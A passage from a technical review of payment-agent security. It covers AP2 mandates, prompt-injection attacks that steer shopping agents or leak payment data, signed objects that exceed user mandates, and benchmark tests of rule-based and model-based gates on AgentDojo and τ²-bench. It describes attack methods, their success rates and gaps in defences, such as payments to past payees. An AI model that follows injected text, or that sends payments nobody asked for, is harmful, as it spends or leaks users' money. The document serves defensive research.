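A user who will be absent during the purchase signs "open" mandates in advance on the trusted surface. These set limits, such as which merchants the agent may pay and how much, and name the agent's public key. The agent later fills a cart and signs "closed" mandates for it with its own key. The merchant and the credential provider each check the closed mandates against the user's limits. If they cannot tell whether a limit has been met, they can ask the user to return and approve the purchase directly.

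| Record | Who signs when the user is present | Who signs when the user is absent |
|---|---|---|
| The merchant's offer | Merchant | Merchant |
| Open mandates, with limits | Not used | User |
| Closed mandates, for one cart | User | Agent |

A valid signature proves that the holder of a key approved the signed contents and that nobody has changed them since. AP2 also lets a trusted company that provides the agent sign with its own key instead of the user's. The signature then proves only that the company's key was used, and the merchant has to trust that the company asked the user. Neither kind of signature proves that the agent chose what the user wanted.

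The check on an absent user's limits is a gate in the sense used here. AP2 requires it to be ordinary deterministic code, and the parties that run it are outside the agent's control. A hijacked agent cannot skip the check for payments that go through the protocol, because the agent needs the token. How much the check stops depends on the limits written into the mandate.

Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026), in *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, note that AP2's security document calls preventing prompt injection infeasible and relies on limits to bound the harm. They examined the two sample shopping agents in AP2 version 0.2. The sample for purchases made while the user is absent sets a list of payees and a range of amounts. The sample for purchases made while the user is present sets no limits, and AP2's software kit reports no violations when the list of limits is empty. A developer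 who starts from the second sample has only the user's attention as a safeguard.

### Steering the agent before anyone signs

Several teams have attacked the part of the purchase that comes before the signatures. Debi, Zhu and Sen Gupta (2026), in *Whispers of Wealth*, built a shopping system on an earlier version of AP2, with separate Gemini-2.5-Flash agents for the shopper, the merchant, the payment processor and the credential provider. In every trial of the ranking attack, the user asked for basketball shoes for outdoor use.

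In ten ordinary trials, the agent ranked sensible products first. When the attackers put instructions in a product's description, the agent ranked that product first in all ten trials, and in six of them the ranking clearly contradicted the user's request. In a different attack, a malicious user tried to get other customers' payment data through the chat. The attack exposed data in two of ten trials and led to a partial attempt in three more.

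The experiment is small. Two successes in ten are compatible with a true rate of about 6% to 51%, and all the shopping trials used the same request. A high ranking also does not complete a purchase, because a user who is present still has to approve the cart. But every mandate in the attacked runs was valid, and AP2's cryptography could not have been expected to flag the false ranking.

Louck and colleagues followed the attacks through to the signed cart, assuming an honest user and a malicious merchant. They used the small Gemini Flash-Lite models that AP2's sample agents specify by default. Instructions in the merchant's text got the agent to fetch another user's payment details in 90% of attempts. Other instructions produced a cart that did not match what the user had been shown in 56% of attempts. AP2's limits cannot stop the leak of payment details, because the agent fetches those details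 before any mandate exists.

Their remaining attack used no instruction. Instead, the merchant's text made a false claim about stock or about how one product related to another, and the agent switched from the cheaper item to a more expensive one in 73.3% of attempts. The attack worked on all seventeen Google models they tested. Of two models from other companies, one resisted almost completely, and the attack succeeded against it only 1.2% of the time. The attack is close to ordinary false advertising, and a human shopper might fall for it too. As with the altered bill, the agent does its job properly but with false data.

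Louck and colleagues' defence, A-VIP, ties each lookup of payment details to the session that requested it and each item in the cart to the listing the agent saw. In their tests, this blocked the leaks of payment details and the mismatched carts with no false alarms. It could not block the purchase of the more expensive item, because the item was listed at the price charged. A-VIP flags such purchases and asks the user about them.

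In *Beyond the Mandate*, a broader review, Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026) catalogued 48 threats to AP2 version 0.2 and rated eight as high-risk in at least one type of deployment. They found no complete public deployment to test, so they built their own and demonstrated attacks covering all eight. The count shows that AP2 can be attacked in many places, but not how often attacks happen, since nobody was using the test system to buy anything.

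### When valid signatures add up to too much

Even if nobody misleads the agent, a series of correct steps can exceed what the user approved. Jiang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols*, looked for this problem in AP2 and three other protocols. They modeled each protocol in Tamarin, a program that searches for message sequences that break a stated rule, such as "one authorization causes at most one payment". Their adversary could repeat, reorder and suppress messages, and the agent could make any move the protocol allowed. They reproduced 46 known or calibration cases and found 40 new inconsistencies. Many involved retries, simultaneous sessions or reused credentials, which a check on one message at a time would miss.

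You, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Signed, Valid, and Unauthorized*, measured how well existing checks handle this problem in cryptocurrency wallets, where agents pay with tokens such as USDC that are meant to keep the value of a dollar. They define a mandate as

$$\mathcal{M} = (c, a, Y, \kappa, [t_0, t_1]),$$

where $c$ is the blockchain, $a$ the token, $Y$ the set of approved payees, $\kappa$ the cap on the total and $[t_0, t_1]$ the period in which payments may happen. A series of transfers with amounts $v_i$ complies if each one uses the right blockchain and token, pays someone in $Y$ within the period, and

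$$\sum_i v_i \leq \kappa.$$

A signed object, such as a payment authorization, complies with the mandate only if nobody holding it could cause a series of transfers that violates the mandate. This is a much stricter test than checking whether the fields on the screen look right.

Suppose a buyer approves a payment of at most 25 dollars to a coffee shop by Friday. The agent signs an authorization for 25 dollars, the connection fails, and the agent signs another. Both have the right payee, token, amount and date, so every field passes. But each has its own serial number, so the shop can redeem both and collect 50 dollars. The test set contained 30 such pairs, and every existing type of check that applied to them accepted all 30.

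You and colleagues generated 2,130 signed objects, correct and faulty, and ran nearly 63,000 short programs that tried to misuse them on a local copy of the payment contracts. The programs broke the mandate with 1,680 of the objects and failed with the other 450. One of the checks they compared was a policy guard, their model of a rule-based guard like the one the Safe wallet offers. It compared addresses with an approved list, matched the amount, token and blockchain, and refused unlimited allowances. It accepted 646 of the 1,680 unauthorized objects (38%) and rejected 108 of the 450 authorized ones (24%).

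Some of the accepted objects were permits, which give a named party an allowance to spend from the user's account. One permit named the approved payee, allowed exactly the approved amount of 285.09 USDC and had a deadline before the mandate's expiry. But the deadline applied only to submitting the permit. After the permit was submitted, the allowance did not expire, and its holder could send the money to anyone. In the test, the full amount went to an attacker's address 30 days after the mandate had expired.

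Before a wallet signs an object, the checker built by You and colleagues, Closure, works out who could receive money, the most that could be paid in total, and when. It made no mistakes on the 2,130 objects. Because the same people wrote the checker and most of the attacks, they also used an independent program that composed its own attacks. That program found working attacks on 49 of the 56 unauthorized objects in its sample and on none that Closure had accepted.

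The 38% depends on the mix of faults tested, because the authors chose the kinds of fault and generated 30 objects for each combination of fault and object type. It therefore doesn't estimate how often a policy guard fails in use. Closure also takes the mandate as given. If a merchant's false claim about stock leads the agent to choose a more expensive item within the user's limits, the payment respects the mandate and Closure accepts it.

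### What a user has to see

When the rules cannot settle a payment, the gate can refer it to the user, but the value of the user's answer depends on what the user sees. Aviv and colleagues' security requirements for AP2 therefore include a trusted surface that shows the mandate faithfully. In the 2025 theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit, as You and colleagues recount, the signing screen displayed one transaction while the approvers signed another.

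An accurate display of the fields may still mislead. For a permit like the one above, the screen would show the right shop, amount and deadline. You et al. suggest a plain description of what the signature allows, "anyone holding this can send up to 25 USDC to any address, forever", which few buyers would approve for a coffee subscription.

The user also needs something to compare the payment with. In the bill example, accurately displaying the altered account number doesn't help a user who has never seen the genuine one. A note that the account differs from the one the supplier used last month would help, provided the earlier record is trustworthy. Cryptocurrency attackers already exploit hurried comparisons by creating addresses whose first and last characters match those of a familiar payee.

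To expose the steered purchases that Louck and colleagues describe, the screen would have to show that the agent had passed over a cheaper item or spent more than the user asked. A-VIP's prompts depend on this comparison. Users can avoid many of these prompts by stating a budget in advance, because spending within it needs no further approval. But a merchant can then steer the agent into spending up to the limit without triggering a prompt.

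Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' warning about tired reviewers is a reason to keep approval prompts rare. But neither that warning nor Aljumaily and colleagues' simulation of repeated requests measures how quickly real shoppers stop reading, so designers can't use either to determine how many prompts a day are too many. Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues (2026) found in *I-HITL* that approval also fails if the agent can reach the approval channel.

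### The banks' warning

Six banks that published joint principles for shopping agents on 22 September 2026 were also mainly worried about consent and liability. *Banks Say Consumers Unsure AI Agents Are on Their Side* (PYMNTS, 2026) lists them as ASB Bank, Bank of America, Capital One, Commonwealth Bank of Australia, ING and NatWest. They reported that customers fear agents will buy the wrong thing, overspend or lose money to scams, and that customers do not know who will help them if this happens. The banks expect more disputes and more fraud, in which criminals might impersonate agents or merchants, or take over genuine agents. They also complained that the rules on who bears a loss are unclear and that dispute procedures leave out some of the companies involved.

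According to The Straits Times' *AI shopping bots raise scam, fraud and data-privacy risks, banks warn*, the report also raised practical concerns about agents that ask for customers' card details and type them into websites, or that steer users towards payment methods with weaker protection. An agent that types in a card number bypasses AP2's mandates, so the protocol's checks on them don't apply. The banks want to discuss several proposals with policymakers, including a duty to disclose that an agent is involved in a transaction, more openness about how agents make decisions and safeguards for customer data. Banks have a stake in which payment methods agents favour, but their complaint about liability doesn't depend on it.

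AP2's developers had described much of the same problem before the banks' report. In AP2's documentation, they write that existing payment systems assume a human at a trusted screen and cannot establish whether an agent has authority to pay, which leaves it unclear who is liable. They propose a common open protocol so that every bank and merchant can assess the same signed evidence.

The records would settle a dispute in which an agent paid a merchant outside the user's signed limits, because they would show the violation and which company failed to check for it. They would be less useful to a customer whose agent was misled into a purchase within the limits, because all the signatures would be valid and would count as evidence that the customer had agreed. AP2's specification doesn't cover how to resolve disputes, so the banks' question of who pays in such a case remains open.

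## Benchmark tests of fixed payment rules

An audit can find that a check is missing, but to measure what the check would stop, researchers need an agent, a set of attacks and a way to count how many succeed. Many take the attacks and the scoring method from AgentDojo, the benchmark whose simulated bank supplied the bill example.

### AgentDojo's bank

Debenedetti and colleagues released AgentDojo in 2024 with 97 user tasks in four suites: banking, travel, office work and the messaging service Slack. The banking suite has 16 user tasks and nine attack goals. Five of the goals are to send the attacker a transfer that carries a piece of private information, such as the user's phone model. The other four are to send as much money as possible, split $30,000 into three transfers, redirect a recurring payment, and set a password the attacker chose.

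Pairing every user task with every attacker goal gives $16 \times 9 = 144$ test cases. Each case puts the attack text somewhere the agent has to look to do the user's task. Fixed functions then score the attacker's goal and the user's task separately. Utility under attack is the share of attacked runs in which the agent still completes the user's task.

Debenedetti and colleagues wanted other researchers to keep adding attacks, because a defence can easily be built to stop any fixed one. Papers from 2026 still use the bank, often with a 2024 attack: a message in the user's name saying that another task must come first. How well the old attacks work now depends heavily on the model. In *Kairos* (2026), attacks on an undefended GPT-4.1 agent succeeded in 43.1% of banking cases. Le, Gondi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Defense*, measured 49% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash across AgentDojo,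 but left GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 out of the comparison because attacks on them almost never succeeded even without a defence. A benchmark can't show what a gate blocks unless the model proposes tool calls that the gate should stop.

### From a written policy to three rules

The most detailed test of fixed rules on this bank comes from Yu and colleagues. Their system, NOMOS, is a compiler that turns a policy written in ordinary English into a gate. AgentDojo has no written policy, so they wrote a one-page policy of the kind a bank's procedures might contain. NOMOS then works in four steps:

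1. A program splits the policy into clauses.
2. A language model proposes rules for each clause, choosing the conditions from a fixed list. It does this five times, because its answers vary.
3. A program checks whether each proposed rule can work with the tools the agent has, and repairs or drops those that can't.
4. The compiler keeps the rules that most of the five attempts produced and stores each one with the sentence it came from.

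The language model has no further part in the gate. For the bank, the compiler produced three rules:

| Rule | Calls it covers | When it blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient | Sending or scheduling a payment | The user has not named the recipient, and the recipient is not in the transaction history |
| Password | Changing the password | The new password did not come from the user's own messages |
| Request | All five tools that change something | Nothing in the user's messages counts as asking for a change |

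An earlier version of the policy also required a separate confirmation from the user. AgentDojo's users give one instruction and never reply, so this requirement interfered with legitimate tasks. Yu and colleagues replaced it after looking only at runs without attacks. The change seems fair, but it means they adjusted the policy to the same tasks they later used to measure how much it hindered legitimate work.

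### What the gate blocked

The agent ran on gemma-4-26B, an open-weight model small enough for a company to run on its own machines. Yu and colleagues ran the 144 cases twice. The attacker succeeded in 134 of 288 runs (46.5%) without a defence and in none with the gate.

A zero like this could mean that the gate blocked the attacks or that the model ignored them. To find out, Yu and colleagues counted the pairs in which the agent proposed a call containing the attacker's account or password. They found 122 in the gated runs, and the gate refused the attacker's call in all of them. They then ran 144 more pairs with an attack adapted to the rules, which added claims that the user had approved the payment and that the payee was already known. The agent proposed the attacker's call in 61 of those pairs, and the gate again refused it each time. Across both sets, the recipient rule blocked the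 attacker's call in 128 of the 183 pairs, the password rule in 35 and the request rule in 20.

The adapted attack was weak, succeeding in only 34.7% of pairs against the undefended agent. If anything, the extra claims seem to have made the text less persuasive. The gate ignores such claims anyway, because it takes facts only from the fields of tool results and the user's messages. An attacker who understood the rules would more likely look for a payment that the rules allow.

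The request rule's 20 pairs were attempts to redirect a recurring payment, which the agent does with a tool that the recipient rule doesn't cover. The request rule may protect less than this count suggests, because the word "pay" in a request for some other payment could have satisfied it.

With a second agent model, Llama-3.3-70B, the same three rules reduced the attack success rate from 44.1% to zero over 140 gated pairs. Llama proposed the attacker's call about as often as gemma did.

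With no attacker present, the gemma agent completed 38 of 48 runs without the gate (79.2%) and 34 of 48 with it (70.8%). The 48 runs are only 16 tasks repeated three times, and the 95% interval for the difference extends from a loss of 20.8 points to a gain of 2.1. The gate refused three calls in these runs. Two of the refusals stopped the genuine payment in the bill task, and the third stopped a refund that the agent had mistakenly addressed to the user's own account. The rest of the gap came from runs where the gate refused nothing, so some of it is probably chance. Under attack, the agent completed slightly more of the users' tasks with the gate (67.4%) than without it (64.9%).

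Benign utility fell much further in some of AgentDojo's other suites, for which Yu and colleagues wrote similar policies. It fell by 5 percentage points on travel, 22.5 on office work and 76.2 on Slack, from 90.5% to 14.3%. Slack users ask the agent to summarise an article a colleague posted, so the agent finds the link in what it reads. The rule blocks such links because an attacker's link arrives in the same way. Protecting payments reduced utility less because most users in the simulated bank name the payee or have paid them before. A company whose agent pays invoices from new suppliers should expect a drop closer to the one on Slack.

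### Payments to people the account has paid before

The gate let some injected payments through. In 8 of the 288 gated pairs, the injected text caused the agent to send money to someone already in the transaction history. The text asked the agent to send the attacker a transfer that included the account number of a person with whom the user had recently eaten pizza. The agent misunderstood and sent the money to that person, or in one case to another past payee. These payments totaled $710. The adapted attack produced 7 more such payments in 144 pairs, totaling $610.

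With Llama-3.3-70B it happened in 11 of 140 pairs, for a total of 41,250 dollars. Nearly all of this came from the goal of splitting a large sum, where the agent sent four instalments of 10,000 dollars for a user who had only asked a question.

The recipient rule permits these payments, as the policy says it should. The request rule missed them because it counts any payment to a known payee as requested. If $K(p)$ means that the user has named payee $p$ or that $p$ is in the history, the two rules together give:

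$$\text{allowed}(p) = K(p) \wedge K(p) = K(p).$$

For payments, the bank's request rule duplicates its recipient rule, so it can never block a payment that the recipient rule has allowed. Tying each payment to its own request is an untested remedy, but a much cruder rule might have stopped payment of the 40,000 dollars. If the gate had required the user to ask for some payment before the agent could make any, a user who had only asked a question would not have met the condition.

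AgentDojo scores all these runs as failed attacks, because the attacker's account received nothing. *Render Before Reading* (2026), which tests a different defence, reports both a strict score like this one and a relaxed score that also counts attempts at the harmful action with incorrect or incomplete values. The relaxed score is closer to what an account holder cares about, because an agent that sends 40,000 dollars to an acquaintance has caused a serious problem even if the attacker gains nothing.

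These payments were also accidental, because none of the nine goals names a past payee as the attacker's chosen recipient. The 2.8% for gemma and 7.9% for Llama-3.3-70B are the rates at which the agent happened to pick one. A former landlord could deliberately exploit this gap by planting text that asks for money. The gate would allow each payment the agent proposed to him, so his success rate would be roughly the rate at which the model follows the planted text. In the gated runs, gemma proposed the attacker's call in 42% of pairs. Nobody has run a test on the bank in which the attacker is a past payee, but it would be easy to add.

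Other gates tested on this bank have the same weakness. The gate in *The Same Zero* (2026) allows transfers to any of the six accounts in the simulated bank, and the one in *aiAuthZ* (2026) uses a list of known payees. Neither list shows whether the user wants to pay one of those people today.

### A policy for each request

*Progent* (2025) describes a system that takes its rules from the user's request instead of a standing policy. When a request arrives, a language model sets permissions for each tool the task needs, including limits on the values in a call. Fixed code then checks every call against these permissions. After a tool returns a result, the model may also decide to update the permissions. An attacker could exploit this step, because the result may contain text he wrote. Yu and colleagues note that a later version of Progent uses a solver, a program for checking logical conditions,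 to determine whether an update narrows or widens the permissions.

A policy made for a single request could in principle catch the payments that NOMOS missed. If the user has only asked a question, the agent needs no permission to pay anyone. Progent reports that its policies cut attack success on AgentDojo from 39.9% to zero when written by hand, and to 1.0% when generated by a model. The generated policies lowered utility by about 3 points, from 79.4% to 76.3%.

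Yu and colleagues ran the version of Progent with generated policies on the banking suite and got worse results, with 5.6% attack success and 62.5% benign utility. They had gemma-4-26B write the policies, and a stronger model might write better ones. They couldn't test the handwritten policies because Progent's public code did not include them. They also tested three defences that come with AgentDojo. Spotlighting puts markers around retrieved text, and prompt repetition restates the user's request after each tool result. The tool filter, a form of capability gating, has the model choose the tools for a task in advance and removes the others.

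| Defence | Attack success | Utility under attack | Benign utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.5% | 64.9% | 79.2% |
| Spotlighting | 36.5% | 66.0% | 77.1% |
| Prompt repetition | 31.9% | 66.0% | 83.3% |
| Tool filter | 11.8% | 49.7% | 58.3% |
| Progent, generated policies | 5.6% | 52.1% | 62.5% |
| NOMOS gate | 0.0% | 67.4% | 70.8% |

With only 16 tasks, the 8.3-point difference in benign utility between Progent and the gate could easily be due to chance. The 15.3-point difference under attack is better supported, with an interval from 3.8 to 29.2 points.

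Of Progent's 16 remaining failures, nine came from a request to pay a bill "like last month", three from the request to pay the bill in a named file, and four from refund requests. None of these requests includes an account number.

The bill in the named file shows the consequence. Under Progent, the model reads the request and permits the agent to open files and send money. It cannot restrict the recipient because the request doesn't specify an account. The agent opens the file, finds the injected text and proposes a transfer to the attacker. Progent allows the transfer because it fits the permissions, and the attacker receives the money.

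Under NOMOS, the agent opens the same file and proposes the same transfer, which was for 50 dollars in the traced run. The gate checks whether the account appears in the user's message or the transaction history. It appears in neither, so the gate refuses the call and reports the broken rule to the agent. Progent left this task open to the attacker. NOMOS blocks the attack, but the same rule also refuses the genuine bill, so the agent can't complete the task.

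The bill "like last month" is easier for a fixed rule to handle. Last month's payee should be in the payment history, so a gate that checks the history can allow the usual payment and still block a transfer to an unfamiliar payee. An operator could extend this to new suppliers by having a person verify each account once, as ScopeGate's approved list requires.

### What gates do when nobody is attacking

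Most of the time an agent faces no attacker, and a gate then matters for the mistakes it catches and the work it obstructs. Reddy and colleagues measured both on the airline tasks of τ²-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves a simulated customer under a written policy. The airline tools allow some actions that the policy forbids. For example, an agent can cancel a ticket against the policy without getting an error. In 78% of the failed runs that Reddy and colleagues studied, the database ended up wrong even though no tool had raised an error.

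Four hand-written gates covered cancellations, baggage, passenger numbers and changes to records the agent hadn't read. With gpt-4o-mini as the agent, the gates raised the share of successful runs from 29.6% to 42.0%. Repeating the test with new random seeds and three times as many runs gave almost the same gain. The share of tasks the agent completed in all five attempts also rose, from 8% to 26%.

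Safety checks usually reduce performance somewhat, but these gates improved it. A forbidden cancellation corrupts the database, which the benchmark counts as a failed task. When a gate blocks the cancellation, the agent gets an explanation and can try again. The improvement was concentrated in the 26 tasks where a gate blocked something, in which success rose from 13.8% to 33.1%. In one task, a customer lies to get a refund. Agents without the gates solved it at most once in 16 attempts, while agents with them solved it every time, because the cancellation gate checks the booking rather than relying on what the customer says.

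Reddy and colleagues tested five candidate gates together, then removed them one at a time. Nearly all the benefit came from the cancellation gate, which blocked 161 calls, all correctly. Removing any of the other four raised the success rate by 3 to 6 points. Even the gate on passenger numbers, which had blocked nothing wrongly, seemed to hinder the agent slightly. A correct refusal doesn't help if the agent doesn't know what to do next, and in one task the agent met the same refusal repeatedly until it failed.

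The gain also depended on the tools being permissive. In τ²-bench's retail tasks, the tools already reject many forbidden changes. The agent succeeded in 37 of 64 runs with gates and 40 without them, a difference that could be due to chance. Reddy and colleagues attribute most of the difference to a bug in a gate. A bank whose transfer tool already enforces limits would gain little from a gate that repeats them.

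The rules that NOMOS compiled from τ²-bench's own policies gave similar results. On the airline tasks, the share of changes that broke the policy fell from 66.3% to 2.6%, and single-run success rose from 39.2% to 47.6%, although the interval for that rise just includes zero. On the retail tasks, violations fell from 30.8% to 6.9% and success barely changed. The airline starting rate of 66.3% assumes that the customer must confirm every change separately. If one "yes" can cover several announced changes, the starting rate is 36.8%, and the drop is still large.

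The airline agents also made far fewer database changes with the gate. Gemma made 116, down from 353 without it. Llama-3.3-70B made 28 in 250 runs, down from 413, but its success rate rose from 22.8% to 46.8%. At least 89 of its 117 successful runs therefore changed nothing in the database. In many of these tasks the right answer is to refuse the customer's request, so a gate that blocks many changes will do well on them. Blocking many changes would help less with an agent whose job is to pay bills.

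### Faults in compiled rules

Having a model write the gates saves an engineer from writing them by hand for every policy, but the model's rules need checking. Of the 79 rules that gemma proposed for the airline, 29 had a structural fault, as did 7 of the 53 for retail. When Yu and colleagues turned off all their checks on a separate set of proposals, 8 of the 14 resulting airline rules and 3 of the 5 retail rules could never have worked. A stronger commercial model made some of the same errors. One of its rules would have blocked every action because it required the customer to log in first, and the system had no login tool.

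Some faulty rules pass a check that covers only names and arguments. A telecom policy told the agent to make sure that a bill was overdue before it sent a payment request. The compiler reversed the condition and banned payment requests whenever a bill was overdue. To find such reversals, Yu and colleagues replay the rules over recordings of the agent working without a gate. The faulty rule would have blocked 47 of the 49 payment requests in successful runs.

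Replaying ordinary work cannot reveal a rule that blocks too little. Mismatched argument names, like the one that disabled Yu and colleagues' email rule, let 15 of 105 attacks through in the Slack suite. Once the compiler repaired the names, no attacks got through, but benign utility fell from 57.1% to 14.3% because the repaired rule also blocked legitimate messages. *The Same Zero* reports nearly the same oversight in a gate that its authors built independently. Two teams making this kind of mistake suggests that operators should test whether each rule ever blocks anything.

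### Using a model as the check

A gate could avoid rigid rules by using a second language model to check each call. *PolicyGuard* describes a verifier that reads the whole conversation, works through a checklist for the tool and reports any missing step to the agent. Yu and colleagues built their own version and compared it with their gate on the airline tasks. Success rates did not differ significantly. The verifier added 347 model calls over 250 conversations and lengthened the average conversation from 21.3 to 37.1 seconds, while the fixed rules took about three millionths of a second per decision. With a smaller verifier that a company could run itself, the share of tasks completed in all five attempts fell to 16%, half the figure for the fixed rules.

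Delays of 16 seconds are tolerable for many payments, but a model's judgement is a bigger worry during an attack. In *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026), small models judged tool calls in AgentDojo's banking tests. One with 7 billion parameters intervened in 32% of calls but only reduced attack success from 8.3% to 6.9%, a difference well within chance. One with 3 billion parameters reduced attack success to zero, but intervened in 91% of calls. Larger models would presumably be better at telling malicious calls from legitimate ones, but they would still read text that an attacker may have written, which fixed rules do not do.

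*Think Before You Act* (2026) splits the checks on each tool call between code and a model. Code checks what can be verified from tool records, such as dates and amounts, and the model answers narrow questions about the conversation, such as whether the user asked for this action. The call goes back to the agent if the code finds a violation or if the model is at least 95% confident that a required answer is no. On telecom tasks, these checks helped all eight agent models tested, including recent ones. The share of tasks that Claude Opus 5.5 completed in all three attempts rose from 74.6% to 82.5%. On airline tasks, four of six models improved on that measure and two got worse.

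The combination might suit payments, since a check has to read the conversation to tell that the user asked a question and never mentioned paying anyone. As built, however, it can't serve as a security gate. The agent gets two chances to revise a flagged call, and after that the system runs the next proposal without checking it. This keeps an agent that hasn't been injected from getting stuck, but an injected agent would get its payment through if it kept proposing it.

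### How much the results can bear

The bank has only 16 tasks, and the 288 pairs reuse them with nine goals. Repeating the runs narrows the uncertainty about these tasks but reveals little about other tasks. This matters more for the number of genuine payments the gate refuses than for its zero attack rate. The gate's rules are fixed, so it will refuse a transfer to an unknown account every time, but a different mix of user requests could easily double the number of genuine payments it refuses.

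Yu and colleagues also wrote the policy, built the gate and devised the adapted attack, and they had access to AgentDojo's goals from the start. They answer that three general rules covered nine goals, and that the gate also worked on airline and retail policies that other people had written without attacks in mind. These are reasonable points, though the airline and retail tests had no injections. The researchers' company has not released the gate's code, so outsiders can read every rule but can't rerun the gate.

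Other groups' results on the bank are broadly compatible. *The Same Zero* compared several defences using a different model, DeepSeek-chat. With a strengthened prompt, the attack success rate was zero in the paper's own test environment, where the model refused the attacks by itself, but 1.9% on AgentDojo's bank. The paper argues that such a zero depends on how the model happens to behave, while a gate's zero comes from refusing the call. In *aiAuthZ*, two models from 2026 resisted the standard attack in all 20 pairs each, so there were no successful attacks for a gate to prevent. The models still proposed seven calls directed at the attacker in the attacked runs, and the gate blocked them. Both agent models in the NOMOS bank tests were open-weight and well behind the frontier, so the fall from 46.5% is a poor guide to how much a gate would add to a stronger model.

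*Indirect Prompt Injections* (Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues, 2025) describes faults in AgentDojo. In some tasks, the attack text replaces information the agent needs. In the bill task, for example, the injection overwrites the items and amounts, so the agent cannot pay the bill correctly even if it ignores the attacker. Other tasks are marked as failed if the agent does what the user asked but also sends one extra message. After repairs to both kinds of task, an undefended GPT-4o agent's utility under attack rose from 60.9% to 72.2%. Published figures for utility under attack, including those in the table above, are therefore probably too low. The ranking of defences may still hold, since each was tested on the same flawed tasks.

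Their more damaging criticism is that AgentDojo's standard attacks are so weak that even a breakable defence can stop them all. They placed a language model between the tools and the agent and told it to rewrite each tool result without any suspicious instructions. This simple filter also reduced attack success on AgentDojo to zero. They then attacked the filter in the Slack suite. AgentDojo's own text never succeeded, injections disguised as harmless background data succeeded 12.5% of the time, and a model that revised its attack after each failure succeeded 30% of the time.

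A gate with fixed rules treats structurally equivalent attacks alike, so better wording would not get past it. A stronger test needs attacks with new goals, such as a payment to a past payee who is in on the fraud. It would also help if people other than the gate's designers wrote the attacks. *APort Vault* (2026) collected 4,371 attempts from a public contest with prize money, in which people tried to talk a payment agent into breaking its policy. However, the contestants could converse with the agent directly, which an attacker who hides text in a bill cannot do.

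Errors in the benchmark's scoring can make a gate look more or less effective than it is. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026) reports that one of the bank's scoring functions, which should check that the subject line of a transfer to the attacker contains the stolen information, accepts any transfer to the attacker. This inflates the count of successful information thefts but doesn't affect the score of a gate that stops the transfer altogether. Another error makes a gate look worse, because one Slack goal counts the calls an agent proposes even if they never run. Llama-3.3-70B kept proposing these calls after each refusal, so AgentDojo reported an attack success rate of 10.5% for a gate that had blocked all of them.

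The bank also leaves out the attack that would be hardest for a gate to detect, a false account number on an otherwise genuine bill. All nine goals instead reach the agent as instructions to do something extra. The attack text also cannot make the attacker a known payee by adding a payment to the transaction history.

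## Tests of gates that ask where a call came from

The NOMOS rules block payment of a new supplier's bill because they reject any account number that appears only in the bill. But a gate that accepted every such number would let anyone who can edit the file choose the payee. Several research groups have looked for an option between these two, using gates that examine how a call came about. Some trace the call's values to the text that supplied them, and others test whether the agent would have proposed the call without a stranger's instructions.

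Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a user asks an agent to pay the electricity bill in a file. An attacker may have added a paragraph requesting a second transfer, or may only have replaced the account number. Most published tests concern instructions like the added paragraph.

### Tracking values through a program

CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), keeps retrieved text away from the model that plans the work. It would handle the electricity bill like this:

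1. A planning model receives the user's request but not the file. It writes a short program that reads the file, extracts the account number and the amount, and makes one transfer.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program and labels the contents of the file with their source.
3. A second model, which has no tools, extracts the account number and the amount. Both values keep the file's label.
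4. Before the transfer, fixed code compares the labels with a policy on which sources may supply a payee.

The added paragraph cannot produce a second transfer, because the program is complete before any model reads the file. The first transfer, which pays the bill, runs if the policy allows files to supply payees and is blocked otherwise.

In tests by He and colleagues, no attack on CaMeL succeeded, but benign utility fell by about 20% and the agent used about five times as many tokens as without a defence. CaMeL did worse in *ROPE* (Ma, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), which tested it on AgentDyn, a benchmark of 60 tasks in which the agent often has to change its plan after reading something. It completed none of the tasks with any of the four models tested. Planning in advance is probably not the whole explanation, because 22 of the tasks name the action and all its details in the request,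 and CaMeL failed those too. It may have been poorly suited to the new tools.

A related system, Prompt Flow Integrity (PFI), shows the planner placeholders instead of untrusted text, which can cause errors. In one AgentDyn task, the user asked the agent to send some access keys to a colleague, whose address was in the inbox. PFI hid the address, so the planner made one up and sent the keys there.

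### Comparing the call with an isolated plan

Gong and Deng (2026), in *PlanGuard*, let the agent read the file normally but compare its calls with a plan from a model that has not seen the file. Their gate has three steps:

1. An isolated planner receives the request and the descriptions of the tools, and lists the calls the request should need. For the electricity bill, these are a call to read the file and a transfer.
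2. When the agent proposes a call, fixed code looks for it in the list. An exact match runs, and a call to a tool that isn't in the list does not.
3. If the tool is in the list but the values differ, a second model decides whether the difference is harmless. It reads the request, the list, the proposed call and the agent's stated reasoning.

The last step handles trivial differences between the plan and the call, such as "last_week" and "lastweek". It reduced the share of benign cases that the gate wrongly blocked from 27.0% to 0.97% in one half of the test set, and from 38.0% to 3.28% in the other. Even the lower rates could matter in long tasks. If each call independently had a 3.28% chance of a false alarm, a task with ten calls would have about a 28% chance of at least one.

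Gong and Deng tested PlanGuard on InjecAgent, a benchmark with 1,054 attack cases, using DeepSeek-V3.2 for both the agent and the gate's models. They told the agent to obey any command in a tool result, so that its own resistance to injection would not hide the gate's effect. The gate cut the attack success rate from 72.8% to zero. They report the false alarm rate but not benign utility, and they acknowledge the overhead of the extra model calls without measuring it.

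The zero may be weak evidence about bill payments. InjecAgent lists 17 tools for users' tasks and 62 for attackers' goals, so many of its attacks probably need a tool that the user's request doesn't, and fixed code can block those tools by name. But a request to pay a bill puts the transfer tool in the plan. The planner cannot fill in the account number, so both the genuine payment and the one from the added paragraph go to the second model. Gong and Deng concede that when a user asks to pay the bill in an email, the planner can confirm that the user wants a payment but cannot check the values.

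They also argue that an attacker would struggle to influence the second model, because attack text would not fit in a structured field such as a date or an amount. However, the agent's reasoning is free text, and the agent writes it after reading the attacker's paragraph.

DRIFT, a 2025 defence that also derives an expected plan from the request, can reject a correct value when its plan contains a wrong guess. In a task that Ma and colleagues traced, the user asked the agent to summarise a document that Lily had shared and email her the summary. DRIFT's plan included an invented address for Lily. When the agent tried to use the real address from her email, DRIFT rejected it because it differed from the plan, and the summary went to the invented address.

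### Rerunning the agent with weaker commands

AttriGuard, the system built by He and colleagues, has no separate plan. It tests whether a proposed call depends on commands in the retrieved text:

1. The agent reads the bill and proposes a transfer.
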